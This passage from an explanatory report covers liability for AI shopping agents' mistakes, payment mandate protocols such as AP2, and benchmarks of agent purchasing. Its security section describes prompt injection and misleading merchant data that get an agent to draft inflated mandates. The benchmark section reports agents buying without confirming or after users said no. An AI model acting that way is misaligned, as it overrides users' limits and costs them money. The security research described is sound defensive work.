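The approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet gives the man a chance to notice the wrong size before he pays, which is better than getting a refund later. But if he taps "approve" without reading closely, he makes the agent's mistake his own, and his fingerprint or face scan helps to prove that he approved the purchase. Even American Express's protection might not help him then, because the published terms don't settle which record counts as his authenticated intent. The agent deviated from his original request for size 11, but it bought exactly what he approved.

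Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy within set spending limits, categories or time periods. The man would then have no screen to check, and it would matter much more who pays for the boots.

### Why American Express can promise more easily

American Express runs its network and also issues the cards that its protection covers, so it can receive the customer's recorded intent, decide the claim and refund the customer with its own money. In the Visa and Mastercard systems, separate companies hold these roles. Chargeflow also points out that American Express can protect its cardholders without waiting for thousands of banks to agree.

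American Express's protection covers only cards issued by its own two companies, not cards that other banks issue on its network.

Visa and Mastercard don't issue cards to consumers, so to match the promise they would have to make somebody else pay. Issuers could object that they didn't choose the agent, and merchants could object that they shipped what the agent ordered. The agent provider is the most obvious candidate, but it isn't one of the parties in the four-party model.

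The number of banks isn't the whole explanation, because the two networks have imposed large costs on banks before, through zero liability and the liability shift. Those rules concern fraud, which banks can reduce by checking who is paying, but an issuer can do much less to make somebody else's agent order the right item.

American Express also has a commercial reason to be the first to cover agents' mistakes. In a Worldpay survey that Suresh cites, 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, but 95% had at least one concern, and half said fraud protection would make them trust such purchases more. This coverage could attract cautious customers, and the requirements for registered agents and clear instructions would limit its cost.

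A bank that issues Visa cards could make the same promise to its own customers, since a rule that makes them responsible doesn't stop the bank from reimbursing them. But the bank would have to absorb the loss, because it would have no ground for a chargeback. It might also have trouble checking the claims. According to TinyFish, the public dispute guides have no field for what the user told the agent to buy.

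## What can prove what the user asked for?

American Express's protection and the argument that a shop knew about the user's limit both depend on a record of what the user wanted. Banks and shops have rarely needed such records, because people who place their own orders show what they want by ordering it. Several companies are now building systems that record a user's instructions to an agent and reveal any later change to the record.

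### Evidence designed for human shoppers

The records a shop normally uses to contest a fraud claim reveal little about an agent's purchase. If the agent ran on its provider's computers, the device and internet address belong to the provider, and the browsing history shows only how the software searched. Websites have usually recognized automated visitors by their internet address and browser description, but *Securing agentic commerce*, by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, warns that impostors can fake both. The delivery address still links the order to the user, but it doesn't show what the user asked for.

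These records help even less when the user admits sending the agent but complains about its choice. TinyFish gives the example of an agent allowed to spend "under $500 at travel merchants" that books the wrong flight. The account is valid, the price is within the limit and the merchant has done nothing wrong. To judge the complaint, the issuer would need to know what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and why it chose that flight. Visa's 120-day rule for order confirmations does not preserve any of this reasoning.

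### Why 3-D Secure often fails

3-D Secure also checks for a person at the device. An agent tends to fail the first check, which runs without the user's input, and usually can't supply the one-time code or fingerprint that the issuer then asks for.

The ways around this suit few consumer purchases. A shop can link a payment to an earlier one that the cardholder authenticated, but not if the agent has only just found the shop. FBT Gibbons also describes an exemption for virtual cards and cards held by third-party agents, but it is meant for corporate purchasing.

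A better solution is to authenticate users while they are giving instructions. The agent purchases that Visa announced in Europe in July 2026 used passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that users typically unlock with a fingerprint or face scan. TinyFish reports that the purchases met the EU's authentication rules and that more than 30 issuers took part.

One-time codes were losing favor before agents arrived. Mastercard's *Supporting the future of e-commerce with Digital Payment Security Standard* (2025) says they have fallen short for remote payments, and PaymentsJournal notes that many merchants avoid 3-D Secure because it slows checkout. Even if these checks worked perfectly, they would identify only the cardholder and wouldn't record that the cardholder wanted size 43.

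### Google's mandates

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Many descriptions still refer to the first version's Intent Mandate, Cart Mandate and Payment Mandate. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only two types of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may spend. Either can be "open", setting limits for a future purchase, or "closed", authorizing one specific purchase.

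Mandates rely on digital signatures. The signer signs the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed that exact text.

If the user is present, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final order.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, shows the order and the payment to the user.
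3. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the order it signed, and its payment processor takes the money. Both return signed receipts.

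The two mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed order. If anyone changes the size or price afterward, the hash no longer matches. The hash also prevents anyone from using the payment mandate for a different order.

If the user will be absent for the purchase, they approve open mandates in advance. These contain the user's limits and the agent's public key, which prevents other agents from using the mandates. Once the agent has found something to buy, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider then check the purchase against the user's limits. They must reject it if it breaks a limit or if they don't recognize one of the limits, though they can also ask the user to come back and approve the purchase directly.

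| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs, and when | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable products, quantities and merchants | The user, before leaving | Merchant |
| Open payment | Price range or budget, and permitted payees, cards and payment dates | The user, before leaving | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed checkout | The merchant's signed order and its hash | The user if present, otherwise the agent, once the order is final | Merchant |
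| Closed payment | Amount, payee, card and the same hash | The user if present, otherwise the agent, once the order is final | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows either the user or the agent provider to sign the user's instructions. The user signs with a digital credential they hold, while the provider obtains the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. If the provider signs and its agent then buys the wrong thing, the main evidence of the user's instructions carries the signature of the company the user is complaining about. An issuer should probably give that evidence less weight.

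Many purchases will also have no mandate. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates*, mandates apply only if both the merchant and the agent's platform support them. If an agent fills in an ordinary checkout page, the order has no mandate attached.

### "Running shoes, size 43, under $120, by Friday"

Suppose a man gives his agent this instruction on Monday and leaves it to shop alone. The agent drafts a pair of open mandates, which in plain English might read:

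- Buy one pair from this list of three running shoes, all in size 43.
- Buy from either of these two shops.
- Pay no more than $119.99, with this card.
- Pay no later than Friday night.
- Only this agent may use these mandates, and they expire on Friday night.

He approves them with his fingerprint, but they already differ from what he typed. AP2 has no standard way to express "running shoes" or "size 43", so the agent has listed product codes for particular models in that size. The only standard date limit applies to the payment, not the delivery. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but a shop that doesn't recognize one has to refuse the purchase or ask for the user's approval.

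**A clear breach.** The agent tries to pay $139. The credential provider compares that amount with the limit and refuses to release a token. If the provider skipped the check and the payment went through, the open and closed payment mandates would together prove that the man approved $119.99 and the agent paid $139.

The user might still lose a credit card claim that depends on what the shop knew. AP2 puts the price limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the shop's payment processor but not to the shop. A court would have to decide whether the processor's knowledge counts as the shop's.

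**A clear match.** On Wednesday the agent pays $109 for a pair on the list, and it arrives on Thursday. The man says he never asked for it. The shop can produce the open mandate that lists this model and the order that matches it. Unless someone stole his key or tampered with the approval screen, he should lose the dispute. Mandates are probably most useful to honest shops in cases like this, where a customer blames the agent for a purchase he approved.

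**The request may contain a vague term.** The user meant that the shoes should be delivered "by Friday", but the signed mandate he approved contains a payment deadline instead. The agent pays on Thursday, and the shoes arrive the following Monday, two days after his race. He can argue that the agent mistranslated his request, but AP2 has no standard field for his original words. They may survive only in the chat history, which the provider controls.

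**An unstated condition.** The shoes match every limit and arrive on time, but they are too narrow and the sale was final. He had assumed that he could return them. A sample order in AP2's documentation includes the shop's return policy, so the record might prove that the shop disclosed its terms to the agent, but not that he would have refused them. In 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine described a requirement that the purchase be refundable, but the standard limits in AP2 version 0.2 don't include it.

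In all four cases, the signature proves that he approved certain limits for a certain agent and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove what he meant by "by Friday", or why the agent chose a final-sale pair when it could have bought a returnable one. American Express avoids much of this problem by excluding subjective requests from its protection.

A mandate can even make the user's position worse. If he had asked for "comfortable" shoes, the agent would have had to turn that word into a list of products. By approving the list, he would arguably have accepted the agent's judgment of what is comfortable.

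The record also has to reach whoever decides the dispute. AP2's specification names the agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate, and both may have an interest in the outcome. It does not specify how long anyone must keep mandates or how an issuer would obtain them, though it says automatic retrieval would be very useful.

### Recognizing the agent and restricting the token

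Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in late 2025 to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. The agent signs its request to the merchant's website. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the merchant reconstructs the signed text from the request, checks the signature with the agent's public key, and checks that the agent is in Visa's registry. The signature is valid only for a limited time and can't be reused, according to Cloudflare, which worked on the system with Visa. Further signed data can help the merchant recognize the customer and take the payment.

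The protocol has a field called "Agent Intent", which indicates whether a trusted agent has come to look up product details or to buy, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The name is misleading here, because a shop can be certain that it is dealing with an approved agent and still not know that the user wanted size 43.

Visa handles the user's instructions separately. Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* describes a process in which users verify their identity to approve a "purchase intent". The agent receives an ID number for that instruction and includes it when requesting the card token, which ties the payment to the instruction. But Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) acknowledges that purchases without a human present still need new models for signed intent and liability.

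Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, in March 2026. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026) describes it as a way to connect the consumer's authorization, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* adds that it lets merchants judge whether to ask an absent user for confirmation. Because it is compatible with AP2, it probably shares AP2's difficulty with vague requests.

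Restricted payment tokens prevent some errors but do not document them. A token limited to $109 at one shop could be used to buy either size 42 or size 43, so it would not stop an agent from ordering the wrong size.

### A shared record of changing instructions

A single signed mandate is least useful when instructions last for months. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases fit the budget, but the fourth takes the total over the limit. The card is valid and the fourth shop has done nothing wrong, so somebody has to keep a running total to catch the breach. AP2 has a budget limit that requires this, but if the agent uses cards from two digital wallets, each wallet may have a record of only part of the spending.

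On September 1, 2026, EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card networks, proposed a shared system called "Intent Services" (EMVCo, 2026). Authorized companies could use it to register, look up and update what the user had allowed, before, during and after a purchase. The draft framework focuses on cases where instructions have to be managed over time, such as recurring purchases and cumulative budgets.

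Such a system would also help when users change their minds. Subscription Insider gives the example of a user who tells an agent to keep ordering dog food for no more than $80 a month. If the user cancels that instruction on June 3 and the agent orders again on June 5, the old mandate still has a valid signature. A shared record could show that the permission had ended two days earlier. Recording the cancellation there might protect the user better than sending the agent provider a message that the bank never sees, though federal law wouldn't necessarily treat the entry as notice to the bank.

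The draft would give the parties a shared record of an instruction such as "by Friday", but would not make its meaning any clearer. It also does not require anyone to do anything yet. Public comments closed on September 30, and EMVCo may later add ways to identify agents and mark their payments. Eric Grover, a payments consultant quoted in Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026), welcomed the effort but called technical agreement among competing networks "notoriously slow and highly political".

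### What security tests have found

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and try to limit the damage. If a web page hijacked the agent with the running-shoe mandate, the agent could at worst buy one unsuitable pair from the list for $119.99. The limits protect the user only if they were right when the user approved them.

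Tests have found weaknesses at that stage. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examined the first version of AP2 and warned that correct signatures don't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. According to a summary in *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), prompt injection could change how the agent ranked products and make it leak user data. Another team found that attackers could reuse the first version's mandates, and version 0.2 added defenses against this.

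Aviv and colleagues then analyzed version 0.2. They identified 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five ways to build the system. Eight outside experts scored a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings were in the same severity band as the original ratings.

The researchers built working demonstrations of all eight high-risk threats. In one, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. Misleading information from a merchant causes the agent to draft a mandate for up to $80 with no restriction on the seller, and the user approves the higher limit as a margin for extra costs. The merchant then charges $80. Every signature is valid, and in a dispute the record would count against the user.

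Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum and reject any figure above the user's own limit. To do this, the screen would need a copy of the original request that the agent couldn't change. Such a copy would also have helped the man whose "by Friday" turned into a payment deadline.

Seven of the 48 threats concern accountability. For example, the mandate may name a marketplace as the merchant but not identify the seller that set the price and terms.

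No complete public AP2 system existed when the researchers ran their tests, so they attacked one they had built themselves. Their results show that a manipulated purchase can still have valid signatures, but not how often this would happen with a commercial agent. They also didn't test whether issuers' and networks' fraud checks would have stopped the payments.

### The privacy cost

A more detailed record of a user's instructions helps more in a dispute, but it also reveals more about the user. A card statement usually shows a shop and an amount, while a mandate can show which medicine someone wanted, how much they were prepared to pay and what else they would have accepted.

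AP2 limits this by having the agent disclose only what each company needs. The shoe shop can confirm that the pair it sold was on the man's list without seeing the other two models. The credential provider and the card network see the price but not the shoes, and the shared hash lets someone match the two mandates in a dispute. Hiding the price limit from the shop also makes sense, because a shop that knew he would pay $119.99 might charge him that. But hiding it also makes it harder for him to argue later that the shop knew his limit.

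EMVCo's shared system could be more intrusive, because it would keep instructions for as long as they remained active, including instructions for things the agent never bought. The draft provides for "authorised retrieval", so the intrusion would depend largely on who gets authorization and for what. An issuer investigating a dispute has a good reason to look up a customer's monthly gambling budget, but a lender deciding whether to offer that customer a loan does not.

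Deleting records can also destroy evidence that a user or shop needs later, which is why Aviv and colleagues count deletion requirements among their 48 threats. Visa's 120-day minimum for order confirmations is already too short for some disputes over late deliveries. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the signed mandates and the user's original request until the last dispute deadline has passed, and then delete them. The rest of the user's conversation with the agent could be deleted much sooner, since it is likely to be the most revealing part and will seldom decide who pays.

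## How often do purchasing agents go wrong?

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often AI agents buy things their users didn't want, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in simulated shops. In these tests, agents almost always keep to a clear price limit. But they often miss the product that best fits the request, and some will pay a seller twice for the same thing.

### The wrong item

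*EComAgentBench* (2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks. The user's requirements were spread across the request, a profile of the user, and clarifications. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found a suitable product in 57.1% of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 47.0%. GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements in the request but only 70% of those in the profile. A product generally had to meet every requirement to count as suitable, so a real shopper might have accepted some of the products counted as failures. Newer models have since replaced both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

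Agents can fail in more ways when they buy several things at once. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested whether agents could fill a basket within a budget, using coupons that couldn't always be combined. The best of 22 configurations succeeded in 61.2% of 291 tasks.

Agents also guess when they should ask. In one example from *iPrefBench* (2026), a user wanted a ride "with friends". The agent assumed a group of no more than four and booked a car with one seat too few. *ShopSimulator* (2026) looked at the mistakes an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, made when pressing the "buy" button. In nearly 80% of those mistakes, the model bought without confirming the details or after the user had said no.

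Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested when agents buy without asking. They had 16 models decide whether to buy clothes and hotel rooms for a user, and changed one fact at a time, such as the price or the return policy. When the product was a poor match for the user's taste, the models still bought it 89% of the time. Fifteen people judged the same kinds of cases as if the agent were shopping for them. For poor matches, they allowed an automatic purchase in only 29% of their answers, said the agent should ask first in 47%, and said it should not buy in 24%.

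### Broken limits and double payments

When the price was 20% above the user's stated limit, the same 16 models bought in only 0.4% of cases. Even the models with the highest purchase rates in other cases stopped buying.

The models paid much less attention to whether the user could undo the purchase. When instructions encouraged them to act alone, they held back on only 17% of purchases of final-sale clothes and 10% of nonrefundable hotel bookings. The human judges were more cautious. Even when the product suited the user, the price was normal and returns were possible, they didn't allow an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers.

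If the experiments are a good guide, agents seldom exceed a price limit and much more often make a poor choice within it. That would be a problem for users, because the protection American Express has announced excludes subjective requests.

Double payments are clearer mistakes. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 tasks each that required buying financial data. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid in USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit. Five models made no payment or budget errors, while the worst, DeepSeek V4 Pro, made them in 35% of its tasks. Agents paid twice for the same data in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked for a second payment.

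Three of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, were among the best in this test, each completing 79 of the 80 tasks. However, the researchers ran each task only once per model, and even a model that makes no payment errors in 80 tasks could have a true error rate of nearly 4%, or tens of thousands of errors in a million purchases. The researchers work for BlockRun, which sells access to AI models.

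An agent may also pay twice because it can't tell whether its first attempt worked. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 12 tasks, such as making a booking, the agent got an unclear reply to its first attempt. The agents completed 67 of 180 runs when the action had gone through, about as many as with a clear reply, but only 14 of 180 when it hadn't. In 235 of 310 cases, they neither found out what had happened nor retried successfully. Missing bookings were a bigger problem for these models than duplicate ones. The test didn't include the leading closed models.

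### Position and presentation

Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, partly to test whether agents favored options because of their place in a list. Another experiment, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), found that an agent preferred products in the top row of a results page. An "overall pick" badge had more than three times as much effect as being in the top row, while a "sponsored" tag made the agent less likely to choose a product. Telling the agent to ignore position weakened its preference for the top row but didn't remove it.

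*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents shop when a marketplace promotes some products over others. The study used nine imitation marketplaces and requests that each had one best product. Each agent tried every task three times in a neutral version of the marketplace and three times in a version with eight common sales techniques, including paid placement, scarcity messages and costs that appear late. The products and prices were the same in both versions. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the version with sales techniques.

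Paid placement harmed agents' choices the most. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol always bought the best product in the neutral general store, but only 63.3% of the time once the store had sponsored placements. In a further test, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The better position therefore changed how the agents judged the product as well as whether they saw it.

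Newer models and more reasoning improved results. With every sales technique in use, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product at low reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 51.7% of the time at low effort and 90% at high effort. But with a larger catalog of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort failed in all 50 runs because it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. Requiring it to define the user's goal before searching and check its decision before buying raised its success rate there to 80%.

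The agents in those 50 runs still bought products that met every firm requirement, so a user might never learn that a better one was on a later page. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tried several similar techniques and found an effect in the same direction but of a different size, so 17.3% is a poor guide to shopping in general.

Other experiments disagree about how much the order of results affects agents. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that changing the order of the first search results shifted the answers of nine models by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points, although the tasks involved finding information, not shopping. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models and more in people. Order probably matters most when an agent has to decide how far to search.

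Claims about popularity seem to sway agents more consistently than position does. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), messages such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced the accuracy of every model's shopping choices by 18.5% to 24.5%. Position had hardly any effect on Gemini 3 Pro.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how much more a seller can charge for a product by adding a sales message. The researchers showed a model two similar products, added a message to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the model chose the product with the message at least 95% of the time for each of six messages, but the price increase needed to cancel out the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On $100 headphones, the strongest message was worth about $21 to the seller. The researchers used older models,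 such as GPT-4o. They also point out that a claim about popularity can be useful information, so an agent that responds to it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

### Dishonest sellers

The same models differed widely when sellers tried to cheat them. Of the 26 tasks that Chen and colleagues designed around dishonest sellers, GPT-6 Astra passed all of them and the smaller GPT-6 Luna passed two. Nine of the 12 models fell for at least one trick. The most common was a quote above the seller's own list price, which agents accepted in 60 of 343 cases.

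An agent that runs a business also has to choose its suppliers. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), all 18 models bought some stock from fraudulent suppliers. The models contacted these suppliers about equally often, but Claude Opus 4.7 placed an order after 4.0% of contacts and GPT-5.6 Sol after 31.7%.

A seller can also overcharge an agent without exceeding the user's spending limit. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had AI buyers negotiate with AI sellers. Buyers with ordinary or generous budgets never exceeded them, but many told the seller how much they could spend when asked, and then overpaid. If a user allows $150 for boots that the shop would have sold for $110, an agent that pays $150 has followed its instructions but cost the user an extra $40.

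### Agents with real money

In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell employees' belongings for a week without asking anyone to approve the deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that agents for 69 employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One participant received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but the company didn't count unwanted purchases, so the error rate is unknown.

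Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it gave some people its strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5, and others the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku on average, and the mean price in the market was about $20. The people with Haiku didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the people with Opus rated theirs 4.05.

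Payments between software systems are much smaller. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) analyzed 1,068 real payments by AI agents for online services. The median payment was $0.007, and 20.3% failed. In simulated traffic based on these records, agents retried 70% of failed payments, and 65% of the retries led to a double payment. The real payments came from only six agents, and one agent made more than four fifths of them.

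Individual mishaps sometimes reach the news. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes an investor, Matt Smith, who received 72 eggs although his shopping list included none. His agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart and couldn't explain why. According to the agent, Smith checked out the cart himself without catching the mistake.

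Agents that sell things can lose money too. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded one in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Stories like these don't show how often agents go wrong, because nobody reports the orders that went well.

### Why chargebacks would give the wrong number

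No dispute or refund rate for agent purchases appears to have been published. Evidora claims that early merchant data show higher chargeback rates for agent checkouts in several categories, but the claim is too vague to yield an estimate. Agent purchases also have no reason code of their own, so disputes about them can't be separated from the worldwide total, which Chargeflow puts at a projected 286 million for 2026.

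Companies are already preparing for these disputes. In November 2026, Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, started giving merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on agent orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Card networks could at least count these disputes if they marked each one that involved an agent's token.

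Even an exact count of disputes would miss most mistakes. People don't dispute mistakes they don't notice, such as paying an extra $2.45, as Haiku did, or missing a better laptop on page 40. Many errors are too small to pursue. Srivastava and Paul calculate that a single human review costs 143 times as much as the median payment in their data. The count would also leave out users who return an unwanted item and those who have no grounds for a dispute.

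Some disputes are false, such as those from customers who blame the agent for a purchase they regret, and these raise the count of agent errors. PayPal also warns sellers that automated systems may falsely claim that goods never arrived. Without a record of what the user asked for, a bank will struggle to tell false complaints about an agent from honest ones.

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a provider's agents make a million purchases a month.

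| Step | Assumption | Number per month |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted purchases | 3% of all purchases | 30,000 |
| Unwanted purchases that users notice | 60% of the unwanted purchases | 18,000 |
| Honest disputes | 15% of those that users notice | 2,700 |
| False disputes | 0.1% of all purchases | 1,000 |
| All disputes | Honest and false disputes together | 3,700 |

The dispute rate would be 0.37%, about an eighth of the true error rate. If the provider then halved its agents' errors while false disputes doubled, the total number of disputes would fall only to 3,350. Someone who saw only chargebacks would conclude that the agents had barely improved.

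A better way to measure this would be to ask a random sample of users about their agents' recent purchases and compare each order with the original request. Providers have the records to do this. Shops could also compare return rates for agents' orders and people's own orders of the same products.

### When many agents make the same mistake

Human shoppers mostly make mistakes independently, but agents that run on the same model can share a weakness. When a seller asked for a second payment in the tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times. If a provider moved its users from a model that refuses such requests to one that pays, many accounts could start losing money on the same day.

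Statisticians call such errors correlated, and they make the monthly total much harder to predict. If each of n purchases has a probability p of going wrong, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). With a million purchases a month and a 3% error rate, the average is 30,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 170, so nearly every month would have between 29,500 and 30,500 errors. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 17,000, and the total could easily double from one month to the next.

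Suppose the provider in the illustration releases a faulty update that makes its agents place every order twice for one day. At about 33,000 purchases a day, the fault would produce more unwanted orders than ordinary mistakes do in a month. Duplicates are easy to spot. If users notice 90% of them and again dispute 15% of those, they would file about 4,500 disputes, compared with 3,700 in a normal month. The same fault at a provider 65 times as large would cause about as many disputes as Visa's entire network handled on an average day in 2025.

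Card networks have dealt with waves of disputes before, for example when a merchant goes bankrupt and many customers never receive their goods. Those claims all concern one merchant, whereas a faulty agent could spread its mistakes over thousands of shops and banks. Each might see only a few odd orders, judge them one at a time, and not realize that they had the same cause as cases elsewhere.

Agents' sensitivity to popularity could make the effects of a faulty update worse. If the update led many agents to buy the wrong charger, the charger's sales figures would rise, and other companies' agents might then choose it because it appeared to be a bestseller.

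A shared fault is also easier to trace and fix than scattered mistakes. The provider can search its records for every order placed after the update and ask shops to cancel those that haven't shipped. For the duplicate orders, that would work much better than waiting for thousands of users to notice and call their banks, but only if the provider discovers the fault within hours and tells the shops.

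## Should refunds cover authorized mistakes, and who should pay for them?

Under current US rules, the user usually pays for an AI agent's mistakes, despite having little control over how the agent works. There is a good economic argument for making someone else pay, at least for some mistakes.

### Who can prevent a mistake most cheaply?

A common principle in law and economics is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Lawyers often call this party the least-cost avoider. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularized the idea in his 1970 book, The Costs of Accidents. The card networks' liability shift follows similar reasoning by putting fraud losses on whoever could have checked the buyer.

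Suppose an agent gets 3% of purchases wrong, and each mistake costs the user $15 after any refund from the shop. Mistakes then cost an average of 45 cents per purchase. The provider can cut the error rate to 1% by having a second model compare each order with the request. This costs 5 cents per purchase and saves 30 cents. The user could instead spend a minute checking each order, but at $30 an hour that minute is worth 50 cents, more than the 45 cents the check could save.

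If users bear the losses, adding the check costs the provider 5 cents and saves its users 30. The provider might still add it to attract customers, but only if they can tell which agents make fewer mistakes. In Anthropic's experimental market, people with the weaker model didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. If the provider bears the losses, it has a reason to add the check even if customers don't notice.

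The remaining mistakes cost an average of 15 cents per purchase, and preventing them might cost more than it would save. Most users would rather pay an extra 15 cents per purchase than occasionally lose $420 on a useless plane ticket. A provider with a million purchases a month can spread these losses across its customers, but it would need reserves or insurance for a fault that affected many of them at once.

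The four main parties to a purchase have different information and different ways to prevent a mistake:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| User | What they want, including anything they left unsaid | The instructions, the spending limits and the choice of agent |
| Agent provider | The request, the agent's steps, and mistakes across all its users | The model, its checks, and when it asks for approval |
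| Merchant | Its listing and stock, the order and the delivery address | The listing, checks on unusual orders, and the return policy |
| Issuer | The amount, the merchant, earlier payments and any spending cap | Whether to approve the payment, and how easily the user can cut off the agent |

The agent's provider is the best candidate to pay when the agent breaks a clear limit, places an order twice or follows instructions hidden on a web page. A card issuer can't see whether an agent ordered size 10 boots or size 11, but it should pay if it offers a spending cap and then approves a payment above it. A merchant should pay for mistakes caused by an inaccurate listing.

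Users should generally pay when they change their minds or give the wrong model number for a dishwasher. It is harder to decide who should pay when instructions are vague. Someone who asks for a trip to "Paris" and means Paris, Texas, could have been clearer, but the provider could also have made its agent ask. An agent that asked about every possible ambiguity would be useless, so a fair test might be whether a careful human assistant would have asked.

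The party that can prevent a mistake isn't always the one that can undo it most cheaply. Suppose an agent orders $140 boots in the wrong size. The shop can resell them at full price, so the loss may be only $15 for postage and handling. If the shop takes the boots back and the agent's provider pays the $15, the user loses nothing, the shop is no worse off, and the provider still has a reason to improve the agent.

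Making providers pay works only if there is a provider and it has money. People at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium pointed out that users who build their own agents have no other company to pursue. One attendee suggested that states license AI providers and require surety bonds, which would cover users' losses if a provider couldn't. Others worried about the burden on startups, since licenses to transmit money in 49 states can cost more than $1 million and take two years to obtain.

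### The case against wide refunds

A user who is sure of a refund has less reason to write clear instructions or read an approval screen. Insurers face the same problem, which economists call moral hazard, and often respond by making the customer bear part of each loss. A refund rule for agents could do the same. Even with a full refund, the user would have to make a claim and wait for the right boots.

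False claims by users who regret a purchase are probably a bigger problem. Published estimates of how many card disputes are false tend to come from companies that sell protection against false disputes, so the estimates are a poor basis for policy. Signed records of users' requests would expose only some of the false claims.

Disputes also cost money no matter who is right, and Visa's $600 arbitration fee is more than four times the price of a $140 pair of boots. If agents place a fifth of a shop's orders and users dispute 3% of those, these disputes alone amount to 0.6% of all orders, or 40% of Visa's 1.5% monitoring threshold.

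Mastercard also monitors merchants' dispute rates, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). An honest shop could therefore face penalties because of other companies' software. This is a good reason not to fund wider refunds through ordinary chargebacks. If the provider reimbursed the user directly, the shop would keep its sale and its dispute rate wouldn't change.

Refunds would also raise prices. If merchants paid for refunds, they would probably charge all their customers more, including people who never use an agent. If providers paid, they could recover the cost from their own users, which seems fairer.

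Companies that expect to pay for agents' mistakes may refuse to deal with agents. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major US banks are already moving to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts. In October 2026, JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon warned about "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risks of a "liability transfer", according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* from RUSI, a British defense and security think tank.

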